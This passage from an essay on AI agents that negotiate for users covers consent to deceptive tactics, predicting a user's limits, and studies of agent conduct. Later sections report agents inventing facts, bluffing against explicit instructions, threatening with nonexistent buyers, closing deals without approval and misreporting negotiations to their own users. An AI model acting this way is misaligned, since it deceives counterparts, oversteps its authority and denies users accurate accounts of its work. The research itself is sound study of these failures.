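Now suppose Owen reads the draft message, understands that the offer is invented and writes, "Yes, send it." The agent then has his actual consent, and he can't complain that it acted without permission if the sale goes badly.

The buyer can still object. Owen can waive his own claims, such as his claim that nobody should use his name for a lie, but he can't waive the buyer's claim not to be tricked into paying $8,900 for a car she could have had for $8,200. Carr's argument would have solved this problem by showing that the buyer had consented too, but she has accepted the rules of a game only if she knows she is playing it.

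AI developers have begun to write rules that bear on this. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, states that Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with", and extends this to misleading impressions created by technically true statements. In a negotiation, it says, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Under that rule, Owen's "Yes, send it" would make no difference. OpenAI's approach gives the user more say. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule and reports that users can explicitly override rules of that level. "Whatever it takes" would hardly count as explicit, since it doesn't mention lying. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*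 (2026), honesty in the October 2026 version means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", while a separate value, care, includes attending to those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A model haggling over a car would have difficulty following those norms because people disagree about what they are. Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet its own standards.

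Anthropic still seems to be working out how its models should negotiate. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) recounts an October 2026 Financial Times report that the company was consulting law firms about how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting the other side. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to an account of the report by 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models that bargain with each other and weighing how often an agent should check with its user. It has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules. If such a document mentioned invented offers, it would record Owen's actual consent or refusal instead of leaving it to be guessed, but the buyer would not have signed it.

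## How accurately one person's limits can be predicted

An agent that invents a rival offer without Owen's explicit permission is predicting that he wouldn't object. Researchers can test such predictions by comparing them with what people say when asked.

An agent can have a high success rate without knowing anything about its individual users. About 24 percent of people lean clearly towards letting an agent misrepresent their position, by an estimate from Mell and colleagues' third study. An agent that assumed that nobody did would be right about 76 percent of its users, even if it had never interacted with them. To show that it knows something about Owen, an agent has to predict his limits more accurately than this blanket guess does, for the tactic and deal in question.

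### How well relatives predict patients' wishes

Doctors have a similar problem when a patient is unconscious, and they often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. To test these *surrogates*, researchers ask patients which treatments they would accept in hypothetical illnesses, and separately ask the surrogates to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* reports that the surrogates in that review were right 68 percent of the time, and that those chosen by the patients did not do significantly better than next of kin assigned by law. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median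 agreement of 71 percent, with a range from 33 to 100 percent.

Even these figures may overstate what surrogates know about the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates were right 76.5 percent of the time when predicting patients' choices after an imagined stroke. The published counts for three of the four scenarios allow the surrogates' accuracy to be compared with that of someone who gives the same answer for every patient.

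| Choice | Surrogates right | Same answer for every patient |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% (drug) |
| Clot removal or the drug | 87% | 90.5% (drug) |
| Joining a standard trial or taking the drug | 74% | 78.5% (drug) |

The surrogates did worse each time than a stranger who knew only what most patients preferred. Researchers often correct for this kind of easy agreement with a statistic called kappa:

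kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the first scenario, 97.5 percent of patients chose the drug, and surrogates predicted the drug equally often. Random guesses in those proportions would match the patients' choices about 95.1 percent of the time. The surrogates' predictions matched 96 percent of the time, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was the highest kappa of the four scenarios, and the lowest was −0.02.

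Projection is one source of error. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. It also suggests that some errors come from differences in how much risk the two people would accept rather than from misunderstanding what the partner wanted.

The evidence conflicts on whether surrogates do better after talking with the patient. The dementia review lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29 percent increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values. The 2006 review found no significant improvement from earlier discussion. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to answer that they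 don't know. If so, talking with a user could make an agent more willing to guess without making its guesses better.

The medical comparison is useful because there, too, someone has to predict a particular person's wishes about a sensitive matter, often from general remarks. But the situations differ in several ways. More than 90 percent of the scenarios in the 2006 review concerned treatment to save or prolong life, which is very different from negotiating the price of a car. Surrogates have usually known the patient for years. They can't ask an unconscious patient, whereas Owen's agent can probably text him. Doing nothing is also a decision about a patient's treatment, while the agent can go on selling the car without mentioning a rival offer.

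### Language models that imitate a person

An AI agent may retain more details about a person than a relative does. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The transcripts averaged almost 6,500 words. The participants also answered 150 core questions from the General Social Survey, which covers politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the paper's revised version) then received information about one participant at a time and predicted their answers, without access to the answer it was predicting.

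Participants answered the survey again two weeks later, and their two sets of answers agreed 79.5 percent of the time. That gives a benchmark for the models. The last column of the table shows how far each method moved from the blanket guess towards it:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3)

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
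| Short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

A demographic profile therefore hardly improved predictions, while two hours of conversation closed half the gap. An open-weight model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' interviews and answers did even better, at 75.2 percent, but an agent could use that method only if many other users had already answered the same questions about deception.

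The retest figure is a benchmark that a model can exceed. If someone answers "yes" to a question 80 percent of the time, depending on mood, two of their answers will agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). But a model that always predicts "yes" for this person will be right 80 percent of the time.

Researchers often report accuracy as a percentage of the retest figure, which can make a model look better than it is. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports the results from the original version of Park and colleagues' study this way, as about 85 percent for interviews and 70 percent for demographics. In the revised data, always guessing the most common answer would score 75 percent by that measure. The same caution applies to the *digital twins*, or models of individual people, built from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia and colleagues' dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to more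 than 500 questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites an accuracy of 72 percent for these twins, or 88 percent of the retest figure. Neither number shows how much the twins improved on guessing the most common answer.

An agent also needs to predict how its user would judge a new situation. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* describes a test in which researchers invited the original participants to new studies and compared each person's answers with their digital twin's. Peng and Toubia (2026), in *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations*, call the predictive performance of digital twins so far "mixed" and recommend testing them before using them in any particular context.

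Bargaining may be one of the harder contexts to predict. Park and colleagues' participants played five economic games for real money, including the prisoner's dilemma and games about trust and sharing. These games are the closest of their tests to the car sale, and more detailed information about the participants didn't improve the predictions. The average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey combined, while participants' own choices differed by an average of 0.21 between their two attempts. The models' predictions were also closer than people's real choices to the choices that earn the most money. An agent with the same bias might overestimate how far Owen would go for another few hundred dollars.

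### What a good prediction would allow

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built digital twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions that the models had not seen. Across 60 combinations of model, method and amount of information, the best correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.59. If people's views on misrepresentation are about as predictable as their other attitudes, the best correlation for those views would be similar.

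On the misrepresentation part of the ANTI, people's ratings averaged 3.77 on the seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. With a correlation of 0.59, the typical error of a prediction would be:

1.7 × √(1 − 0.59²) ≈ 1.37

That error is 19 percent smaller than the error from guessing 3.77 for everyone. Knowing whether someone was American or Chinese reduced the error by about 12 percent in the excavator experiment, where the gap between countries was unusually large.

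Suppose the agent must be 90 percent sure that its user would rate misrepresentation 5 or higher. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the predicted rating has to be at least 5 + 1.28 × 1.37, or about 6.8. Only one or two users in every 1,000 would have a prediction that high, although more than 230 would actually rate misrepresentation 5 or higher. With a correlation of 0.86, which Park and colleagues' best-informed simulations reached for personality traits, the agent could identify about 55 in every 1,000.

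It is much easier to be sure that a user would rate misrepresentation below 5. With the lower correlation, the agent could be 90 percent sure of this for about 300 of the 1,000 users, because most people rate it below 5 anyway. The model could therefore be useful for recognising people who would probably mind a lie, while being nearly useless for recognising people who would welcome one.

These figures apply to deceptive tactics only if accuracy on ordinary survey questions carries over to them. It may not, because people tend to overstate their own honesty, and a model that learns from what they write about themselves could repeat the error.

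### Ranking what an agent might know

An agent might know its user's nationality or language, the wording of the instruction, the user's past deals and messages, what the user said in a short interview, and the user's explicit answers to questions like those in the ANTI. These run roughly from the weakest to the strongest evidence of the user's limits, but the ranking is a judgement based mostly on studies of other subjects.

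Nationality only weakly predicts one person's limits, even when the country averages are accurate. Park and colleagues' results suggest that adding age, education and political party would not help much. Their participants all lived in the United States, so the study doesn't test nationality.

The wording of an instruction is usually weak evidence too, because Ruth and Owen can both type "whatever it takes" and mean different things. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, raters saw more requests to cheat than the writers said they had made. But an instruction can also state a limit directly, as in "Don't make anything up", which is as good as an explicit answer in a questionnaire and better than an answer from last year.

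A negotiator's past messages probably predict their limits better than their past deals do. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues compared two ways of predicting which products and books people would choose. A standard recommendation method learned from ratings and purchases, while GPT-5 read a user's past reviews, with no special training for the task. The standard method needed around a million recorded interactions to match GPT-5. The researchers attribute this to reviews mentioning characteristics that many items share, whereas a choice concerns one item.

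Something similar may be true of bargaining. If Owen's account shows that he once told a buyer about a rival who didn't exist, the agent knows what he did but not why, or whether he regrets it. If he wrote to a friend that he would do this to a dealer but never to a private buyer, the agent has a rule that covers many future sales. Cruz and colleagues found that predictions were best when they used both kinds of record. They studied taste, though, and people have less reason to hide their opinion of a novel than their opinion of lying.

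How much an interview reveals depends on its length and subject. Two-hour interviews about people's lives and opinions closed half the gap in Park and colleagues' survey. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and each employee and their agent ranked ten books. The agent's ranking matched the employee's on 61 percent of pairs, or about 27 of 45, where random guessing would match 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and for books it may be. The market where agents traded books fell short of what was possible mainly because the agents lacked information about people, not because they traded badly.

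Explicit answers come first on this list because they require the least inference. In Park and colleagues' study, participants' own answers from two weeks earlier predicted their later answers better than any of the models did, including those given the full interview. But about one in five answers changed in that time. The ANTI's items also don't refer to a particular buyer. Owen's answer about exaggerating alternatives would help the agent predict his limits more than anything else on this list, but less than his reaction to the message the agent was about to send.

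Such reactions are easier to collect when the user stays involved. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with an AI that could recommend offers, comment on the player's own offers, or take over completely. Forty-four percent preferred the version that recommended offers and 19 percent the one that took over, but only the latter significantly increased groups' joint gains. Players often changed or ignored the recommendations, which cost them money. In a car sale, such corrections would show the agent its user's limits, but an agent that had taken over completely would receive none.

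### What Anthropic asked its employees

Project Deal, in which Claude traded employees' belongings, shows what developers thought an agent needed to know. Before the market opened, Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes. Anthropic says Claude asked what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they wanted to buy and what they would pay, and whether they had other instructions for how their agent should negotiate or interact. Claude's instructions for each person came from these answers.

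Honesty is not on the list. A participant could have raised it under "other instructions", but the examples Anthropic quotes are about tone and toughness. One employee wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Another told the agent to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Neither example shows whether the agent may falsely claim to have another buyer. Ruth loves to haggle and hates lies, but in such an interview she would have sounded just like someone who didn't mind haggling or lying.

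An instruction about style can also lead an agent to say untrue things. An employee called Rowan asked his agent to write like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. While bargaining for a bicycle, the agent wrote that it had walked until its boots had holes. Rowan's colleagues could see it was a joke, but a stranger might have taken a less theatrical version for a real story of hardship and lowered the price.

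Another agent made up personal details that nobody seems to have asked for. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with an employee's dog, it apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person online, and notes that such inventions show the risks of running such a system without more safeguards. The lie was harmless and gained nothing, but asking how hard to bargain would not have prevented it, because it wasn't a bargaining tactic.

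The interviews did capture some preferences well. One agent predicted its user's taste so accurately that it bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which it didn't know about. Similarly, an agent selling Owen's car could be right that he approves of invented offers but not know that the buyer is his neighbour.

Participants' satisfaction afterwards is weak evidence that the agents understood them. People represented by a weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals about as fair, at 4.06 compared with 4.05 on a scale where 4 was perfectly balanced. If people don't notice that they got a worse price, they are even less likely to notice a false sentence in a conversation they never read.

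### Whether agents keep to limits they know

Even a user who states all their limits clearly needs an agent that keeps to them. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 negotiations over matters such as refunds, rents and second-hand goods. Each agent had instructions like those Owen might give for his car: accept $8,000 or more without asking, check with him about offers between $7,000 and $8,000, and never go below $7,000. In some cases the simulated user raised the minimum halfway through.

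Most agents respected the bottom line. The smallest model agreed to worse terms in 26 percent of negotiations, and the others did so in 1 to 13 percent. Agents were much worse at keeping the bottom line secret, and revealed it to the counterpart in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. In 2 to 23 percent, they made a deal or shared a document without the required approval. After a user tightened the limit, 13 percent of the agreements met only the old limit. Overall, 48 percent of the agreements broke at least one duty in Liu's main score, which covers loyalty, authority and confidentiality.

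The models had at most 120 billion parameters and ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the best current agents may do considerably better. Liu's results also don't show how often the agents lied to counterparts. He published a method for judging false claims but did not use it for these figures.

A limit on lying is harder to enforce than a limit on price, as one of Liu's attempted remedies shows. For one model, he added ordinary program code that checked binding steps such as accepting an offer. This removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements but did not reduce disclosures, because the code did not check the messages. Code can enforce a rule against selling below $7,000 just by comparing two numbers, but enforcing a rule against inventing rival buyers requires interpreting each message and knowing which buyers exist.

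Letting an agent consult its user can make it more likely to misstate the user's limits. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a user, played by another model. Agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average, but they presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4 percent of negotiations, compared with 2.9 percent for agents without one. In one case, the user had described a price as a target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the counterpart that the price was "non-negotiable".

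That is a bluff, which this user had almost explicitly forbidden, so a failure to predict the user's wishes can't explain it. Bluffing of this kind was also not very useful, since its correlation with the payout was only 0.08.

Other misconduct towards counterparts rose from 2.6 to 5.5 percent of negotiations when a user was present. Most of it was inaccurate statements about the negotiation, such as exaggerating how much the other side had raised its offer, and some of these may have been mistakes. Unfounded pressure, including threats to turn to nonexistent buyers, rose from 0.2 to 0.9 percent. Part of the increase came from longer conversations, but a difference remained after Pan and colleagues allowed for length. The rate was also higher, at 3.7 percent, when the user replied to everything with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you".

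The agents misled their own users more often than they misled their counterparts. In about 13 percent of negotiations with a user, the agent misreported what had happened or left out an important alternative. One agent pressed its user to accept a price by falsely claiming that the seller had refused to go lower. The rate of misconduct towards users ranged from 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Real users may ask more questions than simulated ones. But a user who approves a tactic after seeing only the agent's account of a negotiation can't easily tell whether that account is accurate.
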